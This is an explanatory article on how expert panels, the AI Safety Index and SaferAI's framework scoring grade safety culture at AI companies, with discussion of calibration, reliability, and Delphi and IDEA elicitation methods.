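# Structured expert elicitation for judging safety culture at AI companies

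## Safety culture, expert judgement and two meanings of calibration

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining expert judgements under rules fixed in advance. Analysts use it when a decision cannot wait for better data. Safety culture is the set of shared values, beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as profit or a launch date. Outsiders who try to judge the safety culture of companies building advanced AI mostly cannot watch them at work, so they ask people who know the field. It is hard to tell whose opinion to trust, because a company's true culture never becomes known in a form that anyone could use to check those opinions.

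### Safety culture and its parts

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when a group of senior experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in their report on the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Other people took up the term without agreeing on its meaning, and the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). By their definition, a nuclear organisation has a safety culture if its characteristics and the attitudes of its people ensure that safety issues get as much attention as they deserve, "as an overriding priority".

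In 1992 the same advisers partly revised their 1986 verdict on Chernobyl. They now wrote for the IAEA that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture", and that the deficiency extended beyond the plant to the Soviet bodies that designed and regulated reactors. In 1986 they had relied on what the Soviet authorities presented at a meeting in Vienna, where the authorities blamed the operating staff almost entirely. Later information about the design of the reactor and its control rods shifted much of the blame away from the operators, and some of their supposed violations of the rules had not been violations. So in the case that gave safety culture its name, leading experts partly misjudged an organisation because they relied on its own government's account. Anyone who grades an AI company from the company's publications runs a similar risk.

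Later definitions centre on the conflict between goals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines safety culture in terms of a collective commitment to emphasise safety over competing goals, and its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists nine associated traits. One is leadership commitment, which the NRC looks for in what leaders decide and do. Another is an environment in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC had issued a separate policy on this in 1996, after managers at the Millstone nuclear plant retaliated against whistleblowers.

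Safety culture also includes learning from incidents, which was missing at Chernobyl. An accident in 1975 at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad had already pointed to major weaknesses in the design, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened there or why. Speaking up and learning can also fail together, as in the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people in the scattered teams at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk, but the organisation as a whole did not act on it.

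People who write about safety culture usually also include the power to stop work, so that someone close to a hazard can halt a job without first persuading others to accept the delay. The IAEA's advisers wanted every operator's safety policy to state that safety overrides the demands of production if necessary. That principle has little effect unless someone present has the authority to act on it. In an AI company, the equivalent would be the authority to hold back a model's release or interrupt its training.

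Regulators have begun to apply these ideas to AI. The code of practice in *AI Act Documents*, a European Union code that AI companies can sign, commits signatories to a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of its signs. In these examples, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about risk. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, they use the internal reporting channels, and nobody suffers for giving information to the authorities. The examples do not include a power to halt a release.

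All of these are signs of safety culture. The culture itself is a latent trait, which a judge cannot observe directly and has to infer. The IAEA advisers recognised in 1991 that personal dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible but lead to tangible behaviour, so an assessor has to work back from the behaviour to the attitude. They also recognised that this is difficult, because an organisation can carry out good practices mechanically and everyone who reads a list of good practices will answer, "But this is what we do already".

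Signs can also be ambiguous. The AI Safety Index, in which a panel grades AI companies, draws on evidence such as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). That document records that no whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at Anthropic had become public since the previous edition, which could mean that people had no cause to complain or that they were afraid to. Written commitments have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), 8 of 12 companies score 10% or lower on risk culture, but the scores cover only what the companies put in their published frameworks, so a company's behaviour could be better or worse than its score suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accordingly advises auditors to look beyond whether policies exist and ask whether people in the organisation look for hidden faults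 before these cause an incident.

### Why accidents cannot serve as the check

One would normally test a measure of culture against a criterion, an outside standard that shows whether the measure is right. The obvious criterion is accidents, since companies with good scores should have fewer of them. This does not work for catastrophes because there are too few of them.

Some invented figures illustrate the problem. Suppose that a company with a poor culture has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a company with a good culture has a 0.1% chance. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% for the poor company and 99% for the good one, so an observer who sees ten years without a catastrophe learns almost nothing about which kind of company it is. With five companies of each kind, the chance that none of the ten has a catastrophe in a decade is about 58%, even though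 half of them are ten times as dangerous as the other half.

A catastrophe would be more informative, but the grades are meant to let people act before one happens. Even after a catastrophe, experts would still have to judge how far culture caused it. Six years after Chernobyl, the IAEA's advisers still warned that new information might change their account of the accident.

Smaller accidents are more frequent, and the evidence on them is better. Key, Hu and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation*. They cite several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) that link safety culture to accident rates, personal injuries and staff turnover, and they consider these links stable across industries and countries. They also found that only 32% of the researchers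 in their review had tested whether their instrument predicted anything, perhaps because objective data are hard to collect. An instrument that predicts minor injuries may not predict disasters, since the two may well have different causes.

Counts of minor incidents at AI companies would be hard to interpret. Key and colleagues list willingness to report among the things that go with a good culture, so a company whose culture improves may record more incidents than before. Employees' beliefs about safety can also strengthen or lapse over short periods, so an incident from two years ago is evidence about the company's culture at that time, but not necessarily about its current culture.

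Researchers without a usable accident record have long turned to expert judgement. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published what became the field's founding questionnaire, a set of 40 items, and used it in 20 industrial organisations. To test whether the scores meant anything, he compared them with experienced inspectors' ratings of safety performance, and the two correlated. That is encouraging for the questionnaire if the inspectors were right, but his comparison could not show whether they were, and the same problem arises with experts on AI companies.

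Staff surveys, interviews and on-site observation can also be used to study a culture, but they all need the company's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that audits of organisational safety are uncommon in AI, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that few organisations are qualified to audit the leading developers. For now, then, much of the assessment of safety culture at AI companies depends on expert opinion.

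### Two ways to combine answers

Baret, Révai and colleagues ran a series of expert panels on the capabilities of AI for the OECD. They trace expert elicitation to the need to supplement scientific evidence where it is sparse or missing. A panel answers a target question, which is one whose answer is unknown, and the procedure then has to combine the experts' answers into one.

In behavioural aggregation, the experts talk, usually with a facilitator, until they reach a shared view. Mathematical aggregation uses a rule to combine their separate answers. Under equal weighting, the rule is a plain average. Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who have done better on calibration questions, which come from their field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon know. Cooke's classical model is the best-known performance-weighting method.

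Suppose five experts rate a company from 0 to 10 on how freely its staff can speak up, and write 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9. An equal-weight average gives 5 whatever the reason for the 9, but in a discussion the reason matters. If the fifth expert has spoken to a dozen former employees, the others have good reason to move towards 9. They may also move, however, because the fifth expert is the most senior person in the room, which makes the answer worse. According to Baret and colleagues, a well-run discussion lets experts defer to those who know more, while a badly run one encourages groupthink and overconfidence. Averaging avoids the social pressure but ignores differences in expertise. Performance weights account for those differences, though valid weights are hard to obtain and experts may resent being tested.

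Many procedures mix the two. In a Delphi panel, for example, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The OECD team added a three-hour online meeting between the survey and the revision. The experts often explained in the meeting how their views had changed, but they did not revise their survey ratings afterwards. The average ratings were therefore out of date, and the team had to supplement them with an account of the discussion.

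### Two things called calibration

People who want better expert judgement often ask for "calibrated" experts. The word has two meanings, and a panel can be calibrated in either sense without being calibrated in the other.

Probability calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. Cooke calls this statistical accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Now suppose a rater gives a range for each of 20 unknown quantities and is 90% sure each time that the range contains the true value. About 18 of the ranges should contain it. If only 10 do, the rater is badly overconfident. Bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated rater answering independent questions would get 10 or fewer only about seven times in a million.

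Scale alignment is the degree to which different raters mean the same thing by the same grade. If two raters both think that a company's leaders talk about safety sincerely but have never delayed a product for safety reasons, one may give the company a B because most competitors are worse, while the other gives it a D because a nuclear operator with that record would be in serious trouble. They disagree only about what the letters mean. Misalignment can also hide a disagreement about the company, as when two raters both give it a C although one thinks far worse of it and grades more generously. Managers who hold a "calibration meeting" before annual staff reviews are trying to achieve scale alignment.

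The two problems need different remedies. An overconfident rater needs feedback on questions with known answers. The raters who gave a B and a D need a shared description of what each grade requires, or a statistical correction to their grades afterwards. Practice with probabilities would not make their grades agree.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the things rated. The rest is noise, such as a document that one rater missed or a grade given in a bad mood. As a formula:

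reliability = variance from real differences / (variance from real differences + variance from noise)

Suppose that real differences between companies contribute 0.6 to the variance of a single rater's grades and noise contributes 0.4. The reliability of one rater is then 0.6. If five raters grade every company and their noise is independent, averaging their grades cuts the noise variance to 0.4/5 = 0.08 and raises reliability to 0.6/0.68, or about 0.88.

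High reliability does not guarantee validity, the degree to which a rating measures what it is said to measure, because the formula has no term for validity. The companies may differ in how well they write about safety, and all five raters may be responding to the writing. If culture accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6 and polished prose for the other 0.4, and the two are uncorrelated, reliability is still 0.88, but culture explains only 0.2/0.68, or about 29%, of the variation in the averaged grades. Adding raters cannot raise that share above a third, because they all make the same mistake. Panels that work from the same public documents are exposed to this error.

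Poor scale alignment lowers reliability when different raters grade different companies, because a company's grade then depends partly on who graded it. If every rater grades every company, a severe rater lowers all the grades together and the ranking stays the same. Probability calibration is separate, because an expert can be excellent at assigning probabilities to events and still grade a company's culture on how well the evidence is written.

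### A grade that never resolves

Probability calibration is the most attractive of these properties to test because the test is objective, but it requires questions whose answers can be checked. The OECD's experts judged whether current AI systems could answer questions from tests written for people. Baret and colleagues could reasonably say that this "should be knowable", because in principle someone can give a system the test. No comparable test could settle whether a company deserves a B for safety culture. A leaked memo or a court case would add evidence, perhaps a great deal, but the grade would still be an inference.

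Researchers can ask a rater for a forecast that can later be checked, such as the probability that a named safety executive will leave the company within a year. The resulting score measures how well the rater forecasts departures. Using it to judge the rater's culture grades would require separate evidence that the two are related.

Without a true answer to compare with, four kinds of evidence about a rater remain:

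- Agreement among experts can show that a judgement is not one person's whim, though experts may agree because they have read the same documents.
- Performance on questions with known answers can show that a rater knows the field and is honest about uncertainty, which helps if those skills carry over to judging culture.
- Patterns in the ratings, when several raters grade the same companies or the same invented cases, can reveal who marks severely and who marks erratically.
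- Predictions of other raters' answers give each rater something to forecast that does resolve, since the analyst can see what the others wrote.

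## How expert panels grade AI companies today

Two recent projects come close to an expert assessment of safety culture at AI companies, though both cover much more than culture. In one, a panel reads a file of evidence about each company and gives the company letter grades. In the other, researchers check each company's published safety policy against a long list of criteria.

### The AI Safety Index

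The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts twice a year to grade leading AI companies on safety for its *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, had seven reviewers: six academics and the founder of a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

The Institute's staff first collected evidence on nine companies, up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, such as company policies, technical documentation, test results and press reports. The staff also sent the companies a 35-question questionnaire, which five returned. The staff then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. An indicator is usually a heading with facts about each company under it, and the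 panel does not score it separately.

A reviewer reads the evidence for a domain and gives each company one letter grade for the whole domain, with an optional comment. The grading sheet defines each letter in absolute terms. In governance and accountability, a B means defined roles and accountability measures with minor gaps, and an F means no credible framework. Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts. They graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The Institute's account of its method doesn't include the number of reviewers per domain, so we know only that each domain grade comes from at most seven reviewers.

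Staff at the Future of Life Institute convert the reviewers' letter grades into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. A domain score is the unweighted average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

The table gives the overall results and two scores that bear on culture: the panel's grade for governance and accountability, and the staff's score, from 0 to 10, for the quality of the company's whistleblowing policy.

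| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.5 |

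Small differences can change a letter. The overall grades fit a rule of rounding down, so OpenAI's 2.28 falls 0.02 short of a C+. (The Institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but its discussion of the results gives a C+.)

The freedom to weight indicators can matter far more. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company's whistleblowing policy deserves a B and its treatment of actual whistleblowers an F. If one gives the policy three quarters of the weight and the other gives it one quarter, the first arrives at 2.25, a C, and the second at 0.75, a D-. Those letters are 1.3 points apart on the grade-point scale, nearly the distance between Anthropic and Meta in the overall ranking. The Institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency across the panel.

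Dividing the domains among reviewers affects comparisons between domains. A severe reviewer who grades all nine companies in a domain lowers the grades for the whole domain without changing the companies' ranking. The Institute reports that existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, is the weakest domain across the industry. That could be because the companies are least prepared there, or partly because stricter reviewers graded that domain. Statistical models can separate reviewers' severity from companies' performance, but only with the individual grades.

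### Where safety culture enters the grades

The indicator closest to safety culture is "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", one of four in governance and accountability. It covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear and with confidence that someone will act on them. The staff look for documented whistleblowing cases, the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, and signals from leaders about internal dissent. They also look for outside evidence of psychological safety, leaks, and safety-related departures. Evidence from the last 24 months should count twice as much as older evidence, so that companies get credit for reform.

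For the Institute, good evidence would be at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of a company's staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible retaliation case in the last two years. The evidence sheet for the nine companies contains no such survey. It consists mostly of disputes that reached the press or the courts, few of them about dangerous AI. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination, after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. An arbitration ruling bars a former Meta director from promoting her memoir about the company. In 2021 Alibaba dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Reviewers have to decide how much such cases reveal about what would happen to an engineer who wanted to stop a training run, and reasonable reviewers could differ widely.

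The staff found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported an incident. All three companies received an F for the domain, but the published grade does not show how much the reviewers disagreed.

A company's written policy is easier to score than its conduct. The staff produced the whistleblowing scores in the table by rating each policy on 29 points, such as whether it protects people who investigate reports, and gave a zero wherever they found no information. The panel's reviewers also compared policies with conduct, which these scores do not measure. Meta scored 4.7, not far below the leaders, but the reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba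 Cloud also did not match their policies.

Culture is also part of "Risk Governance", an indicator in the safety frameworks domain. The indicator covers who owns each risk, whether anyone independent oversees it, what the company discloses, and whether the company has a "safety-oriented culture".

All of this has little influence on the overall score. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally within each domain, reporting culture would make up a quarter of one domain out of six, or about 4% of the total. Risk governance would make up another 4%, and only part of that concerns culture. The real shares depend on the weights the reviewers chose, which the Institute has not published as numbers. The Institute concedes that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

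The Institute also concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in this edition, the first in which it did not return the questionnaire. The reviewers also criticised xAI's products and safety testing, so the missing answers may not explain the fall. But a company that stops answering questions gives a panel less to credit, regardless of its actual practices.

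### Scoring the text of a safety framework

The Institute took the risk governance indicator from SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation that also scores companies. It bases its scores on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

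Each criterion has a checklist and is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A document scores 0% if it doesn't mention the topic, 50% if it covers it moderately but with important gaps, and 100% if it leaves almost no room for improvement. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

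Three of the criteria concern culture. "Tone from the top" covers leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, "risk culture" covers risk awareness in daily work, and "speak-up culture" covers channels for raising concerns and protection for the people who use them.

xAI does well on these criteria. It scores 50% for tone from the top, partly because it writes in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security" in developing its models. It also scores 50% for risk culture, partly because it may survey employees for their views on future developments in AI. It scores 75% for speak-up culture because it commits to whistleblower protections, including for staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The scorers did not have to find out whether xAI's leaders act on their stated concern, whether a survey has taken place, or whether an employee has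 ever used the protections. SaferAI's researchers themselves point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public document on a model's properties and test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to share such results.

The wording of a checklist also affects the score. When the Future of Life Institute's staff scored whistleblowing policies, they had the same xAI commitment about government agencies, along with xAI's answers to an earlier questionnaire. They gave xAI 1.0 out of 10. Their 29 checklist items included many details that xAI had not addressed, such as a deadline for acknowledging a report, and each missing detail earned a zero.

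The difference is reversed for OpenAI. SaferAI's researchers gave it 25% for speak-up culture because OpenAI's framework does not promise to protect people who report concerns from retaliation. But OpenAI has a separate public policy on raising concerns, and the Institute's staff gave that policy 10 out of 10 for its provisions against retaliation. The scores could both be right, since they grade different documents, but neither measures whether people at OpenAI speak up.

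SaferAI deliberately assessed only frameworks, because companies publish very different amounts of material and a wider search would favour those that publish most. The limit also makes the scores easy to check, since SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of them. A reader who thinks xAI's 75% is generous can look up the passages behind it. The Index publishes nothing comparable for its letter grades. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third overall and scored 90% for speak-up culture. The published reasoning lets outsiders judge whether that involvement affected the score.

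### What both procedures leave out

People who design expert elicitations usually want experts to answer separately before they hear from each other, state how sure they are, and reconsider after seeing what others think. Some designs add calibration questions. Publishing the spread of answers as well as the average also helps. Neither project does all of these things.

| Element | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's scoring |
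|---|---|---|
| Independent first judgements | Probably; the published method mentions no discussion before grading | No; one researcher scored each criterion first and two others reviewed the scores |
| Stated uncertainty | No; one letter per company and domain | No; one percentage per criterion |
| Feedback rounds | None in the published method | Informal; the team revised scores until few disagreements remained |
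| Calibration questions | None | None |
| Published disagreement | A few remarks about diverging views, but no individual grades | Full reasons for final scores, but no record of the initial differences |

The lack of stated uncertainty does the most harm where evidence is thin. A reviewer who has read convincing evidence that a company ignores its staff will give it an F. A reviewer who has found nothing about a company may also give it an F, or may give it a C because nothing bad has come out. If each reviewer had added a range, such as "F to B" for the company with no evidence, readers could see that the average was uncertain. Without ranges, DeepSeek's F looks the same as an F based on extensive evidence.

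SaferAI's review process probably removed careless mistakes, but it also means that the final scores cannot serve as evidence of agreement between researchers. A second researcher who sees that a colleague has written 50% may well accept that score, even though they might have written 25% without seeing it. To learn how reproducible the scores are, SaferAI would need to have two researchers score the same documents separately, and to publish both sets of scores.

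### How far the grades could serve as a criterion

A researcher who has designed a short staff questionnaire on safety culture might test it by comparing its results with a panel's grades, as Zohar once did with inspectors' ratings. Accidents are too rare to use for this test. Whether the comparison is worthwhile depends on how noisy the grades are and how many companies there are to compare.

The noise depends on the reliability of a single reviewer and on the number of reviewers. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, connects the two. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters with independent noise has reliability r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to:

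reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The individual grades are confidential, so anyone outside the Institute has to assume a value of r for the Index. With a mediocre r of 0.4, the average of seven raters' grades has a reliability of 2.8/3.4, or about 0.82, which is respectable and a good argument for using a panel. If only three of the seven graded a domain, the reliability drops to 0.67. If r is 0.2, even seven raters reach only 0.64.

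These assumed figures also suggest roughly which differences between companies deserve attention. The nine overall scores have a standard deviation of about 0.85. If their reliability is 0.82, the typical error in one score is 0.85 × √(1 − 0.82), or about 0.36. Noise would then be an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about one grade point or more. Anthropic is that far ahead of Meta but not of Google DeepMind, and the order of the bottom five companies could easily have been different with other graders.

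Noise also weakens any correlation between the grades and another measure. This is called attenuation:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_x × reliability_y)

Here r_true is the correlation that two noise-free measures would have. An r_true of 0.8 between the questionnaire and the panel's grades would be an excellent result. If r_true is 0.8, the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8 and the panel's is 0.82, the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.82), or about 0.65. With three reviewers instead of seven, the expected correlation is 0.59.

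Researchers sometimes estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This would be unwise for the Index, because there is no way to tell from published data whether the panel's reliability is 0.82 or 0.64. An observed correlation of 0.5 would become 0.62 with the first value and 0.70 with the second. The formula also requires the errors in the two measures to be unrelated. If both draw on the same documents, they share errors, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

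This problem arises when comparing the two projects, which both grade five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI's overall percentages and the Index's overall scores correlate at 0.87, although SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind and the Index has Google DeepMind well ahead. This correlation is limited evidence that the projects support each other, because SaferAI gave the Institute its evidence base for the safety frameworks domain, so the two are not independent. And with only five companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.99.

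Nine companies are better than five, but still very few. If the questionnaire correlates at 0.7 with the grades across all nine, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.07 to 0.93, so the questionnaire could be anywhere from nearly worthless to nearly perfect. The usual way to calculate this interval is to convert the correlation r to ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of companies, and convert both results back. With nine companies, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to differ significantly from zero in a conventional test. Attenuation lowers the expected correlation to 0.65 even for an excellent questionnaire, so the researcher would miss a real relationship about half the time.

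Passing that test would not prove much either. Whether a company returned the Institute's questionnaire, coded as yes or no, correlates at 0.78 with its overall score. The correlation is partly circular, because the answers are part of the evidence and returning the questionnaire is one of the 37 indicators. It also reflects a divide between a few companies that publish a great deal about safety and others that publish little. Almost any measure that separates these groups will correlate well with the Index, even if it has nothing to do with culture. The governance grade is a closer match to culture than the overall score, but it is even less useful statistically, because four of the nine companies received an F.

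More reviewers would reduce the noise in the grades, and the Institute could let others estimate that noise by publishing each reviewer's grades without names. But neither step would increase the number of companies graded. Even with 50 companies, far more than compete at the frontier, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.7 would run from 0.52 to 0.82. New editions of the Index add little to the sample because they mostly cover the same companies with nearly the same panel, and the staff carry over some of the evidence.

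## Delphi panels and what agreement shows

In the Delphi method, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The method is more than 70 years old, and several newer ways of combining expert opinion are variations on it. Most Delphi panels aim for agreement, so anyone using the method to judge safety culture at AI companies needs to know how much the experts' agreement proves.

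### How a Delphi panel works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the main idea of Delphi in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The idea was to question experts in several rounds, with controlled feedback between rounds. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave the aim as the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) thought the name somewhat misleading because little about the procedure is oracular.

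A panel on AI companies might go like this:

1. The organiser chooses the experts, writes the questions and decides what will end the exercise.
2. Each expert answers alone and writes down reasons.
3. The organiser sends everyone a summary without names. It usually contains the median answer, the interquartile range (which covers the middle half of the answers) and the main reasons for high and low answers.
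4. Each expert answers again, and may keep the old answer.
5. The organiser repeats steps 3 and 4 until the stopping rule applies, and reports the median of the last round as the group's answer.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. Experts whose answers fall outside the interquartile range must defend or reconsider them.

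The anonymity is meant to prevent problems that arise in committees. According to Dalkey, the person who talks most has a strong influence on a group, although how much people talk has very little correlation with how much they know. People also spend much of a meeting on their own interests, and they give in to pressure to conform. All of this could easily happen on a panel about AI companies, since the field is small and some experts may hope for a job or a grant from a company they are grading. But anonymity also makes an expert who has spoken to a dozen former employees look the same in the summary as one who is guessing, unless the reasons they give make the difference clear.

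The stopping rule also matters. Some organisers fix the number of rounds, often at two or three. Others stop once the answers no longer change much, or once the panel meets a definition of consensus. Stopping at consensus is risky because an organiser who keeps asking will usually get it. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that in most cases the spread of answers shrank with every round. Stopping when the answers are stable is safer because a panel can settle into two camps, and readers should know if it has.

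### When a panel counts as having agreed

Delphi panels have no standard definition of consensus. Many require a minimum percentage of experts, often between 70% and 80%, to give a rating in the top part of the scale. Others set a maximum for the interquartile range. The same ratings can count as consensus under one rule but not the other.

In an invented example, twelve experts rate two possible signs of a good safety culture from 1 (useless) to 9 (essential). Their ratings, in ascending order, are:

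- Staff have the power to halt a release: 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9
- The company runs an anonymous staff survey: 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7

| Rule for consensus | Power to halt a release | Anonymous survey |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of experts give 7 or more | Yes (75%) | No (33%) |
| At least 80% of experts give 7 or more | No (75%) | No (33%) |
| Interquartile range of 2 or less | No (2.5) | Yes (1) |

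The percentage rules measure how many experts endorse a sign, while the interquartile range measures only how close together the ratings are. The experts agree closely that a survey is moderately useful. Most of them think the power to halt a release is very important, but two think it is nearly worthless. Organisers could get almost any result by choosing the rule after seeing these ratings, so they have to publish it before the first round.

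The two dissenters may have a good reason that the rest of the panel ought to hear, such as that a written power to halt a release means little if nobody has ever used it. But if they raise their ratings to 7 because they are tired of defending them, the power to halt a release passes all three tests, with 92% endorsement and an interquartile range of 2. The published result would look the same if the others had persuaded them.

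### Choosing signs and rating companies

A Delphi panel could choose the signs of safety culture that assessors should look for, or rate the companies itself. Agreement is easier to interpret when the panel chooses signs.

Choosing signs partly means deciding what "safety culture" should mean and which parts of it matter most. Experts from nuclear power or aviation could contribute a lot to this without knowing how an AI company works inside. Their agreement would be useful in itself because it would give assessors a shared definition. The AI Safety Index leaves the weighting of indicators to each reviewer. A panel could instead rate the importance of the NRC's nine traits or SaferAI's 65 criteria and publish the resulting weights before anyone grades a company. That would remove one source of disagreement between reviewers, but it would not show that companies with the chosen signs are safer.

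Rating a company involves claims of fact, such as whether an engineer who asked to stop a training run would be listened to. A panel can be unanimous about such a claim and still be wrong. Dalkey distinguished factual statements from value judgements, which he thought tended to be vaguer and to have less evidence behind them. The experiments he reported covered only factual questions, so they are more relevant to rating companies than to choosing signs of safety culture.

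### Whether the rounds improve accuracy

In 1968 researchers at RAND ran ten experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 groups of 11 to 30. The students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, estimating quantities of the kind found in an almanac. The researchers knew the correct figures and the students did not. Dalkey reports that anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it less accurate.

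Part of a panel's benefit comes from taking the median of its members' answers, even without feedback. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, and usually closer than most. In the RAND data, the error of the median kept falling as groups grew to 29 people. Larger groups also gave more reproducible results, since the medians of two separate groups correlated more strongly. But Dalkey pointed out that a group pools its members' misinformation along with their information.

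Feedback can make a panel look more certain without making it more accurate. Suppose every expert moves halfway towards the median after the first round. The order of the answers does not change, so the median stays the same, but the spread halves and the panel looks twice as certain. The median can improve only if experts who are close to the truth move less than those who are far from it. Dalkey found that how far the students moved depended on both their distance from the median and their distance from the true answer, so conformity probably did not fully explain their changes.

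He also found that the average error in the first round rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so wide disagreement was a useful warning of error. Because later rounds reduce the spread whether or not they reduce the error, a panel that publishes only its final answers withholds some of that warning from readers.

Harold Sackman, also at RAND, was much more critical. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and concluded that the method was unreliable and that nobody had validated it scientifically. He complained of vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues, and arbitrary choices of experts, whose answers were often indistinguishable from those of laypeople. He called the consensus these studies reported "manipulated group suggestion". He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments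 had established its methods.

Many of these complaints concern badly run studies, and better questions and a better choice of experts would address them. Sackman himself wrote that he had suggested, but not proven, that most Delphi results were invalid. Later experiments gave more favorable results. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found that Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Delphi also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two, but there was no consistent evidence that it did better than other structured procedures.

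Sackman argued that the accuracy of Delphi estimates remains suspect as long as nobody links the questions to an external standard, and this objection applies fully to safety culture. The RAND researchers could look up the answers to their almanac questions, and the students as a group probably knew something about most of them. There is no such reference for a company's culture, and a panel of outsiders may contain no one who knows much about it. In that case, there is no well-informed minority to resist the majority, and further rounds can only make the experts conform.

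### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more recent procedure that keeps Delphi's rounds but does not require consensus. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, call it a modified Delphi approach and mention its use in environmental risk assessment and political science. Experts study the question and make a private first estimate, discuss everyone's estimates with a facilitator, and then make a private second estimate. The organiser combines the results mathematically.

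*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. Experts who still disagree afterwards give different answers. Researchers usually combine the answers by taking an equal-weight average, though some add performance weights.

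To answer an IDEA question about a quantity, an expert gives, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then states how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is supposed to reduce overconfidence, since people find it hard to give a range for a preset confidence level, such as 90%.

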